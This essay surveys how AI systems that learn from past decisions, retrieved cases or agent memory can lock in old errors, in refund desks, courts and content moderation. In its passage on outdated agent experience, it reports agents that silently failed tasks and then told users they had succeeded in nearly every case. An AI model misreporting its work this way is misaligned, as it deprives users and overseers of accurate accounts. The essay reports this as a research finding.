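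The standard way to prevent collapse is to keep the original data in the training set, which counts as a solution because researchers treat those data as correct. An organization's original records show only what its staff decided. If a bank's loan officers wrongly refused 100 self-employed applicants, keeping those files in every training set keeps the model close to the officers' practice, including those 100 mistakes. In Turgeman and Tirer's terms, the model converges on the distribution that the "real" data came from, which here is the bank's past behavior. Keeping the original data can therefore prevent collapse without reducing lock-in.

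Keeping old records can even make a deliberate change harder. Suppose a shop had a 30-day limit on returns for ten years and then extended it to 60 days. A year later, if sales have been steady and staff have applied the new rule, ten out of eleven records of returns between day 31 and day 60 are refusals. A model that learns from all of them, ignores their dates and gives the most common answer will go on refusing until approvals outnumber refusals, ten years after the change. If the shop replaced its data every year, the model would learn the new limit after the first year, but the shop would lose the protection against drift that old records provide. It can get both benefits only if someone removes or relabels the records that the new policy has made obsolete.

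Corrections by staff could supply the fresh information that these loops lack, but a signature alone doesn't add any. If caseworkers independently judge 10% of the drafts and sign the rest unread, about 90% of the new data is model-generated, even though a person signed every letter. The office can't calculate that share unless it records which letters a model drafted and what the caseworker changed. Rules may also discourage corrections, as when British visa officials needed a manager's approval to grant an application that the streaming tool had rated red.

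Even genuine corrections can have no effect on the next model. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 claims that look alike, and caseworkers check ten at random and grant them. The signed letters now contain 90 refusals and ten grants. If the next model copies these proportions, it refuses 90 such claims in the next round and, if the checks continue, 81 in the round after, so the errors halve in about seven rounds. If it gives the most common answer instead, it refuses all 100 again, and in every later round until caseworkers correct more than half or the developer gives their corrections extra weight.

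Staff may also catch wrong grants more easily than wrong refusals, which may come to light only if the claimant appeals. Suppose a model makes 50 wrong grants and 50 wrong refusals, and caseworkers correct half the wrong grants in each round but none of the wrong refusals. If each new model reproduces the error rates left after correction, about six wrong grants and all 50 wrong refusals remain after three rounds. Total errors have fallen by almost half, but nearly nine in ten of those left are wrong refusals.

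## Refund and warranty claims: showing a language model past decisions beside the written rules

A company that doesn't want to train a model on its old decisions can instead retrieve similar past requests and show them to the model next to the written policy. *RAFT* (2026) describes such a system for technical support that looks for closed cases resembling the current problem.

With retrieval, staff can correct or delete a bad record as soon as someone finds it, which may make lock-in easier to escape. Until then, the harm the record does depends on whether the model still copies past decisions when its prompt also includes the written rules.

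### Changing the decision on a similar case

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with refund, warranty and claims requests. They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and eBay, into five or six numbered criteria each and wrote 310 requests. For their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they kept the 65 close calls, which it approved in one to three of four trial decisions. For each request they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, so that three deserved approval under the policy and three deserved denial. The model then decided the request while shown three of these near-copies, each labeled "approve," labeled "deny" or left unlabeled.

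One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covered advertised amenities that didn't work, but not minor inconveniences. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six decisions. Yao and colleagues then added three weak claims as past cases, including one from guests who ran out of hot water because they left the tap on for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the refund when all three claims were labeled "deny," but approved it all six times when they were labeled "approve."

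The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across the 65 requests. Without past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Label on the three past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| No label | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, for an average of 39.1 points.

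### Why strong past cases can hurt a new request

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, DeepSeek approved fewer requests when it saw strong claims than when it saw weak ones. It approved the hot-water refund all six times when it saw the weak claims, but refused it all six times when it saw the strong ones, which included a guest who had no hot water for a whole winter stay. In one refusal, it called the problem a minor inconvenience.

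Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong cases may lead the model to apply a stricter standard to other requests. Or the model may use them to identify what the new request lacks, whether or not the policy makes that detail decisive. The effect was about 25 points both for requests that human annotators would have approved and for those they would have denied, which fits either explanation.

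Correct records had less influence than wrong ones because their labels (approved or denied) and their facts push the model in opposite directions. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests after seeing three correct approvals and 32.1% after three correct denials, a gap of about 8 points. A warranty desk may have wrongly refused strong claims for years. After seeing three such refusals, DeepSeek approved only 6.4% of borderline requests, because both the wrong labels and the strength of the claims made it stricter.

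### Instructions, other models and a searchable store

A company might tell the model to ignore old decisions. Yao and colleagues tested two such instructions in a separate run where the label effect was 39.0 points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria should decide the claim reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. Having the model reason in writing before it answered also helped only partly, reducing the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points on six invented policies.

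Larger models were less likely to follow the labels. Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models, using two sets of near-copies. The near-copies in set 1 often depended on a different criterion from the one that made the request a close call, while those in set 2 changed only the details relevant to that criterion. A positive label effect means "approve" labels raised approvals. A negative facts effect means strong past cases lowered approvals.

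| Model | Label effect, set 1 | Label effect, set 2 | Facts effect, set 1 | Facts effect, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
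| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels on past cases. Opus and Terra showed no detectable label effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels in set 2. Individual decisions can change even when the average effect is near zero. In set 2, for example, "approve" labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. All six models approved fewer requests after seeing strong cases, so past cases can still affect decisions when their labels are removed.

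In these tests, the researchers chose which cases the model saw. To imitate a working system, they ran another test in which a keyword search picked three cases for each request from a store of all 780 near-copies, labeled correctly. Flipping every label in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. When they removed each request's own near-copies, so the search had to return less similar cases, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

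Even correct records did not reliably help. Three annotators judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. Sol agreed with their consensus in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases. When the search added correctly labeled cases, agreement fell by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 points for Opus. The annotators' answers are not a perfect standard, because the policy did not directly settle most of these requests. But a company with a clear policy and a strong model may do better with the policy alone, as in some content moderation systems.

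Past decisions may be more useful where written rules are vague. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes using them to settle questions that general guidelines leave open. According to Yao and colleagues, the paper found precedents more helpful than high-level rules in most of the online communities it studied.

The refund experiment used requests chosen because DeepSeek found them difficult, so the results are weak evidence about clear-cut claims, and other models might find different requests difficult. The researchers wrote the past cases themselves, with help from an AI assistant, and made many of them far more similar to the request than real records might be. When they used near-copies of another, randomly chosen request under the same policy, the label effect was only 6.3 points and could have been due to chance. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a company's real records.

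### When an AI agent stores its own decisions

Yao and colleagues did not add the model's new decisions to the store of past decisions. A working system probably would, which would create a feedback loop even without any training. Researchers have studied such loops in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and often keep a memory of earlier tasks.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to repeat what they did on similar past tasks, including their mistakes. An agent that answered questions about hospital records got 16.9% right with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored every answer it gave, but rose to 38.9% when it stored only answers that matched the correct ones. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, but as in retraining,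 a system can learn from its own output if an independent signal filters out the errors.

Deleting a mistake from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. Suppose an agent at a refund desk sees a few fraudulent claims for headphones and writes itself a rule to refuse refunds on opened headphones. It then refuses 40 honest customers before a supervisor finds the rule and deletes it. The next time the agent summarizes its recent work, it sees 40 refused refunds on opened headphones and writes the same rule again.

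Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for an error that returns in a newly written rule or summary, which is more specific than a model copying mistakes from its records. To limit it, they designed a memory called Anti-Persistence, which logs what the agent did on each task and whether it succeeded. For each new task, the agent can write fresh guidance from the relevant logs, and the system discards that guidance afterwards.

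The researchers compared this design with three others on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. They let the agents' memories grow over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then tested the agents on separate tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over three language models.

| What the agent keeps | Household chores | Online shopping | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
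| Logs, with temporary guidance | 82.7% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 59.9% |
| Logs only | 74.0% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries only | 73.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| Logs, rules and summaries | 70.2% | 44.5% | 33.3% | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence also learns what kind of guidance to write, which may explain part of its lead. A narrower comparison changed only whether the system discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points.

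The evidence that errors return through new summaries is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged rules that were associated with lower success, and found that rules written from the logs of tasks that had used a flagged rule were usually more likely to be flagged too. They make no causal claim, and difficult tasks could produce the same pattern by lowering success whatever rule the agent uses. Stored rules can also be useful. In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Anti-Persistence would not fully solve the headphone problem, because the 40 refusals would still be in the logs.

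### When the stored experience was right

An agent's memory can cause failures even if everything in it was correct when it was recorded. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then do a similar one after the software had changed without warning. In one case, the calendar's participant field changed from "attendees" to "guests." An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again, although it had been given a new description that listed "guests." The calendar accepted the request but saved the meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

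When the documentation didn't fully explain the software, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Up-to-date experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. With complete documentation, agents with no experience nearly always succeeded, but those with outdated experience still failed most of the time. They reported success in 347 of those 348 failures, so a company that relied on its agents' reports would have missed almost all of them.

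The main reason was that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. They looked at it before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. More experience made the problem worse. After a change, agents succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in memory, 33% with three and 26% with ten.

Telling agents that the software had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the saved result and fix any mismatch raised it to 91%, or to 69% when the documentation was incomplete, but took more than twice as many calls to the model. The study used small artificial services and six models, and it tested changes in software rather than in company policy. A notice about a new rule might affect a refund agent more than one about a renamed field. The results still suggest that a company should check what its agents do after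 a change rather than assume that a notice was enough.

### Conclusions that remain after a correction

Agents also store conclusions drawn from other records. Suppose a shop's staff record a charger as faulty, and an agent concludes that the shop should refund every laptop sold with it. If staff later learn that the charger is fine and update the record, the conclusion about refunds stays in the agent's memory.

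*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated conclusions affected a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 runs, the assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored its answers to questions about them. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. Across 462 later questions, the assistant gave about 43 wrong answers (0.907 accuracy) if its outdated conclusions stayed in memory and about 2 (0.996 accuracy) if the researchers removed them. Later corrections led to more errors because the assistant had more time to draw conclusions from the wrong facts.

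The damage was greater on a public test where an answer depends on a chain of facts. When an update made a stored conclusion invalid, keeping that conclusion cut accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553 for one model and from 0.974 to 0.763 for another. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 cases of outdated memories, also found that models do poorly when one change invalidates other memories. Models sometimes failed to use the new information even after identifying a memory as out of date.

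Deleting everything that ever depended on a corrected fact would usually be excessive. If the laptops also had a recalled battery, customers would still deserve refunds even though the charger was fine. Only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions in the simulation needed repair. Chae and colleagues had a language model note which facts supported each conclusion when the assistant stored it. The notes missed up to half of the dependencies, but using them still turned up 95 to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong.

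This kind of provenance makes a correction more complete, but it doesn't help anyone discover that one is needed. In the simulation, the researchers knew which facts were wrong and fixed them on schedule.

### Revoking a precedent

Companies often need to keep outdated records, for example to explain an old decision to a customer or an auditor. Many memory systems therefore mark a record as revoked instead of deleting it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems by giving each an old policy and its replacement. In one example, the new policy no longer let a single reviewer approve a software release.

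Two of the systems returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the new one, although one did so only after the researchers turned off its default filter. The agents saw the text of both policies but not the mark showing which was revoked, and they followed the old one in 43.1% of trials. An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, since the agents couldn't tell which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agents saw them reduced the rate to zero. But a filter works only if revoked records are marked, and when the researchers announced the change in ordinary prose, as in a company memo, three of the five systems stored both policies and never marked the old one.

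Visibly marking outdated text may be enough to stop an agent from relying on it, if the agent can also see the current rule. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle support tickets, found that clearly dated drafts did no harm when the full policy was available. But when the researchers deleted a relevant clause from the policy, most of the agents used a retired note instead, even though it was marked as no longer applicable. A company that withdraws a rule should therefore write down what replaces it.

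Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose a memory that revokes precedents automatically. Each precedent has a key that identifies its subject, such as the return limit for headphones, and a value, such as 30 days. The system counts how often later evidence supports the value (s) or contradicts it (f) and estimates the chance that it is still valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

It revokes the precedent if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would need 25 contradictions to revoke a precedent that had been confirmed ten times, so a second test looks only at recent outcomes. It revokes the precedent if at least three recent outcomes are available and fewer than 34% were successes. Revoked precedents go into an archive, where auditors can find them but searches for current rules don't. New evidence can restore them. Similarly, an overruled court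 decision stays in the law reports, but judges no longer follow it.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA in a simulation where the right way to do a task suddenly reversed. During the reversal, a memory that kept every record active succeeded 21.0% of the time, worse than the 30.9% with no memory. TEPA succeeded 95.0% of the time. When new facts arrived as direct statements, TEPA did no better than overwriting the old fact with the latest one. This suggests that a company needs such a system more for rule changes it has to infer from results than for changes it announces.

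Simple programs, not language models, made the choices in the reversal tests. TEPA also needs a clear key for each precedent, and it got only 4% of answers right on a test that required combining several facts. The larger problem for a refund desk is that a wrongly refused customer who gives up produces no evidence that contradicts the refusal, so TEPA would keep the precedent active.

Retrieval does let a shop apply a policy change much faster. A shop that extends its return limit from 30 to 60 days can remove the old refusals the same day, without retraining a model or waiting years for new approvals to outnumber them. But any rule that an agent has already drawn from those refusals will remain, as will later decisions based on that rule, unless the shop can trace them. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a memory that records these links and keeps outdated records as history. The shop would still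 have to reopen the claims that the agent had already refused.

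## Language models that decide cases from past law

Courts change the law slowly, largely through the cases they decide. Before language models could decide cases, some legal scholars were already warning that AI could freeze the law. In *Cyborg Justice*, Crootof (2019) called this danger "technological–legal lock-in." The introduction gives the example of an Estonian team designing software to decide claims of €7,000 or less, with an appeal to a human judge. Crootof expected courts to mix people and software in this way and thought fully automated judges were unlikely in the near future.

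### The argument that AI would freeze the law

Crootof's argument has four steps:

1. Human judges keep the law up to date. They learn from new experiences, and younger judges replace those who retire.
2. Software fixes the rules that people translate into it. Inertia and lobbying can make a program as hard to change as a statute, and people may not notice that a program is shaping their choices.
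3. A program trained on past cases doesn't update itself. Someone has to retrain it, which takes a budget and probably a legal requirement.
4. Judges who use the software won't make up for this. They are supposed to override it only in unusual cases, but when society changes, outdated results become common. Judges may also come to trust the software too much or lose the skill to question it.

Crootof concludes that rulings would fall further behind social norms over time. Whether that is bad is a question of values, and Crootof accepts that a society may want to lock in some rules, as it does with a constitution. The four steps are empirical claims, which Crootof supports with examples from other fields, including Amazon's résumé software, rather than with measurements from courts.

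The first step draws on *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019). The paper also predicts that AI will push courts toward "codified justice," which favors standard rules over a judge's discretion. But human judges do not reliably prevent lock-in. *Plessy* stood for 58 years, even though the Supreme Court's membership turned over completely in that time. A fair test of AI therefore compares it with the courts as they are, including their delays.

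In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) makes a related argument about rules written as computer code, such as a program that stops someone's benefits when a fraud score passes a set threshold. Hildebrandt writes that such code "scales the past" because it rests on earlier decisions, and "freezes the future" because programmers must settle in advance what each term means. When circumstances change, programmers have to write a new rule, even where a court could reinterpret a word like "reasonable" in the existing one.

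Crootof describes an experiment in which researchers asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Software written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while software written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. The interpretation the programmers coded would then apply to every driver.

Hildebrandt's chapter deliberately excludes systems that predict judgments, and its argument applies less well to language models. A language model can apply the word "reasonable" as it stands to facts that nobody foresaw. It could still favor old law for other reasons, such as the texts it was trained on, so researchers have to test how it decides.

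### How models treated precedent in judges' experiments

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes, and the legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at those crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this, which favored reversing the conviction, and the others received one that didn't, which favored upholding it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied whether the defendant regretted the violence or mocked the tribunal, a difference they considered legally irrelevant.

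GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the share of convictions upheld, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report. It includes results for 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later.

| Who decided | Precedent favored upholding | Precedent favored reversing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

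The judges tended to rule against the precedent, although with so few judges this could be chance. The defendant's character did affect their rulings. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favored upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges upheld it only about 40% of the time.

GPT-4o therefore followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld three quarters of the convictions when the precedent favored reversal. The students' decisions shifted more with the precedent than GPT-4o's did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to uphold convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedent was also only persuasive, meaning the court could reject it, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats binding precedent. Of 14 reruns with different settings and other models, 12 came closer to the students than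 to the judges.

The gap was wider in a more ordinary case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas capped damages for such harm at $250,000, Nebraska had no cap, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Some versions of the case used a firm rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened. Others used a looser standard that pointed to the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived.

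GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. One explanation is that the judges disliked the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. When the looser standard called for the cap and the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party, 18% of judges applied it. Posner and Saran note that a standard leaves room for discretion, so some of these "errors" may have been lawful. The experiment also tests how judges choose between two states' laws, which is only indirectly related to how they treat precedent.

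### Why following the law closely can be a merit or a defect

Legal formalists believe that judges should apply the law as it stands. On that view, GPT-5 did better than the judges, because two people with the same injuries would get the same damages whoever heard their cases. Posner and Saran cite a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to weigh only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many judges also weighed the seriousness of the crime. The study estimated that a statistical model that considered only flight risk could cut jailing by about 42% without any increase in crime.

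Legal realists reply that no rule fits every case, and that judges should sometimes depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. For example, fourteen state supreme courts have struck down damage caps like the one in the experiment as unconstitutional. Judges who saw nothing wrong with a cap would have had less reason to examine it.

Posner and Saran side with the realists on GPT-4o. They argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, unless the students are also better judges than the professionals. This doesn't follow, because students could be better than professionals at ignoring a defendant's manner and worse at most other parts of judging.

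The dispute matters for lock-in only if judges' departures from the law later change it, and an unacknowledged departure usually won't. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so later courts could not adopt it from those reasons. A departure changes the law directly only when a court openly distinguishes or overrules a precedent and explains why.

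Silent departures may still help indirectly, because when judges reach different results in similar cases, the losing side has grounds to appeal and a higher court has a reason to revisit the issue. GPT-5's 200 rulings contained no such disagreement. If every trial court relied on the same model, a higher court could mistake that model's reading for the independent views of many judges and see little reason to review it, as in an information cascade.

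### Whether models notice that the law has changed

A model that follows precedent will cause trouble if it follows one that a court has abandoned. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 examples of the US Supreme Court overruling its earlier decisions. They gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion and asked which cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. The other three models did much worse.

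Some errors were only partial. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, for example, and a model that named only one scored nothing. Other answers named a case that the opinion discussed but didn't overrule, or never mentioned. When Zhang and colleagues named the overruled case and asked the models to confirm it, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, mostly because it often answered "unknown."

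GPT-5 identified 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, though the older group has just 17 examples. These results show that 2025 models misread long opinions, especially old ones. They don't show that the models favor old law, because the models were given the new decision and weren't asked to decide a case.

A larger study found that models have the opposite bias. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes, but courts generally still apply the old law to events that happened before then. A court ruling in 2023 on a loan guarantee from 2016 may therefore need to apply a statute that is no longer in force. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and compared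 the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited.

The score is the number of provisions the model selected in the correct version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. If the court cited four old provisions and the model chose three of them plus an irrelevant one, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. If the model had instead chosen the Civil Code's version of all four, it would have scored zero.

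Huang and colleagues tested each model on samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times. All nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when older law applied. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, after weighting, came from using the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake.

A lack of legal knowledge doesn't explain the models' low scores on old-law cases. Given a single provision, they correctly identified whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute 88 to 100% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which law applies when. A hint about timing helped some models considerably. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10 and 13%. Without a hint, more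 reasoning didn't reliably help.

This is strong evidence against the simple claim that language models keep applying old law. But the Civil Code was already years old when developers built these models, so the study doesn't show what happens when a law changes after a model's training ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests both situations with 312 questions about German statutes. Since January 1, 2025, for example, German tenants have been able to object by email to the end of a lease, while the earlier law required a signed letter. A model trained before the change may give the outdated answer that an email is invalid.

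Prior and colleagues found that models without access to outside sources did far worse on questions about such recent changes. They also found the bias toward newer law when older law governed. Both errors could occur because a model favors the version of the law that was current in its training data and gives too little weight to when the events happened, but neither study establishes this.

The German study also tested a remedy that extracted the date of the events from each question and let the model search only the provisions in force on that date. This substantially improved answers to every type of question, while ordinary web search helped less reliably and tended to favor current law. Crootof's third step is therefore right about a model's weights, which stay the same until someone retrains it, but a court can keep the whole system current by maintaining a dated database of the law.

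### Applying a change and making one

All three benchmarks test whether a model can recognize or apply a change that a court or legislature has already made. Crootof is also concerned about who would make the next change. A model could identify every overruling in American history and still never recommend overruling a precedent now in force. The bias toward newer law doesn't resolve this concern either, because a model that applies the Civil Code to a contract from 2016 is using the wrong statute rather than reforming the law.

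Posner and Saran came closest to testing this when they gave GPT-4o an article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges decide the same case under different philosophies. They asked the model to predict how each judge would rule on the sympathetic war crimes defendant when precedent favored upholding the conviction. It predicted that two would reverse. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the appeal itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Asked to rule as a legal realist, it used moral and practical arguments to defend the existing rule.

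GPT-4o could thus describe a judge who departs from precedent, but it did not depart from precedent itself. This is weak evidence about models in general, since it involves one older model and one case in which upholding the conviction was a reasonable answer. A better test would use precedents that courts later overruled, give a model only what judges knew at the time, and check whether it argues for overruling them.

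Courts could also leave such decisions to people. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes in which a rule applies mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The Estonian design was similar. The law can still change then, but only if someone appeals, and the person best placed to challenge an outdated rule may have a claim too small to justify an appeal.

Human review also works only if judges are willing to disagree with the software, which is Crootof's fourth step. Crootof notes that judges who face more criticism for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it will tend to accept it. British visa officials faced similar pressure when the streaming tool rated an application red. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not test this step, because the models and the judges decided separately.

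### Models trained on a court's own judgments

Posner and Saran used general-purpose models in both experiments. They attribute the models' formalism partly to training on text in which judges and commentators say that judges follow rules. They warn that this conclusion would not carry over to a model fine-tuned for judging. When they wrote *Judge AI*, they knew of no model built to serve as a judge and no evidence about how a fine-tuned model would decide cases.

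Researchers have trained models on judgments for narrower tasks. The two papers by Posner and Saran describe several such projects:

- In India, researchers fine-tuned open models on Supreme Court judgments and the court's official summaries, so that the models could summarize other cases.
- In China, one team trained a model on more than a million legal texts, including judgments, to classify and analyze legal material.
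- In Brazil, a 2022 study trained models to predict the outcomes of federal appeals, and they did so better than human experts.

These are research projects, and none shows that a court has trained a model on its own rulings and then let it decide cases. A model can also influence rulings without learning from past ones. Hildebrandt describes COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use when deciding on detention or parole. Its developer trained it on data about reoffending, so it learned from imperfect outcome labels rather than judges' decisions.

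A model trained on judgments would inherit the problems of learning from decision labels. Unlike a bank's loan files, though, published opinions include reasons, dissents and overrulings. Training on full opinions would expose a model to Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* as well as the ruling, whereas training only on facts and results would expose it to decades of rulings upholding segregation. Posner and Saran doubt, however, that fine-tuning on full opinions would teach a model about sympathy, because judges who are moved by it don't write it down.

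Most proposed rules for such systems concern updating them. Crootof calls for mandatory retraining and a planned end date for each system, with money set aside for both. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years so that they keep up with changing attitudes. Replacement would help only if the new model were trained on something other than the old model's rulings.

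### Whether cheaper lawsuits would speed up legal change

AI could also make the law change faster by affecting how many cases go to trial. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, argues that AI will lead to more trials in some areas of law by making lawyers' work cheaper. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case before they can revise precedent, so more trials give them more chances to do so.

Suppose a used van breaks down and the buyer sues the seller for $10,000. The buyer thinks the suit has a 70% chance of winning, while the seller thinks it has a 50% chance. If a trial costs each side $2,000, the buyer will accept any settlement above $5,000 (70% of $10,000, minus costs), and the seller will pay up to $7,000 (50% of $10,000, plus costs), so they can settle for $6,000. If AI cuts each side's costs to $500, the buyer will want at least $6,500 and the seller will pay no more than $5,500,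 so they will go to court.

But AI also makes it cheaper to write a detailed contract that could specify in advance who pays for repairs. Thompson therefore expects tort law to speed up most clearly, because it covers harms such as assault and defamation, where the two sides usually have no contract. Contract and property law could speed up or slow down, depending on which cost falls further.

This argument is theoretical, and there is no data on whether precedent has begun to change faster. It does address a real weakness of human courts, where many people can't afford to challenge a bad rule. But Thompson notes that overloaded courts may respond by raising fees or restricting who can sue, which would again screen out some of the cases that might have changed the law.

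Courts could also use AI to decide the extra cases. More challenges to old rules would then go to systems that, in the experiments so far, applied existing rules more faithfully than human judges did. In that case, cheaper lawsuits would speed up legal change only where the challenges still reached a judge with the time and authority to reconsider the rule. Thompson warns that faster change could also do harm, because investors may hold back if they can't predict the rules.

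## Content moderation from a written policy instead of past labels

Unlike a court, a social media platform can change its own rules whenever it likes, and any AI system that enforces them has to keep up. The rules are also long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and about 26,000 in that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Moderation is therefore a good test of whether an organization can avoid lock-in by giving a model its written rules instead of its past decisions.

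### A classifier that never sees the rules

Platforms have long relied on classifiers, usually small models that sort posts into categories such as "allowed" and "hate speech." OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method. Staff label thousands of posts according to the platform's policy, and a developer trains the classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier is not given the policy, so it has to learn the rules from what the prohibited posts have in common. It can be fast, accurate and cheap to run, but the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes.

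A platform's records also leave out the violations that nobody noticed. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labeled but that closely resembled posts it had labeled, and judged 35% to be violations. A developer who trained a classifier on Bluesky's uncorrected records would teach it that all 1,000 posts were acceptable.

### A model that reads the policy each time

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that take a written policy and the content to check against it. Each model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives its decision. A platform can change the rules by editing the policy. The models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The larger one fits on a single H100, a data-center chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

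OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general OpenAI model, and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool built the same way as the safeguard models. These figures are low partly because a single mistake on any policy makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

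OpenAI names two drawbacks of moderating from a written policy. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, so they may be worth the effort for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, and in some launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To save money, it first uses small classifiers to pick out content on topics such as biology or self-harm, and then has the reasoning model review only that content. A platform that copies this design still depends on past labels at the first stage. If the platform bans a kind of content that the classifiers never learned to pick out, the reasoning model won't review those posts.

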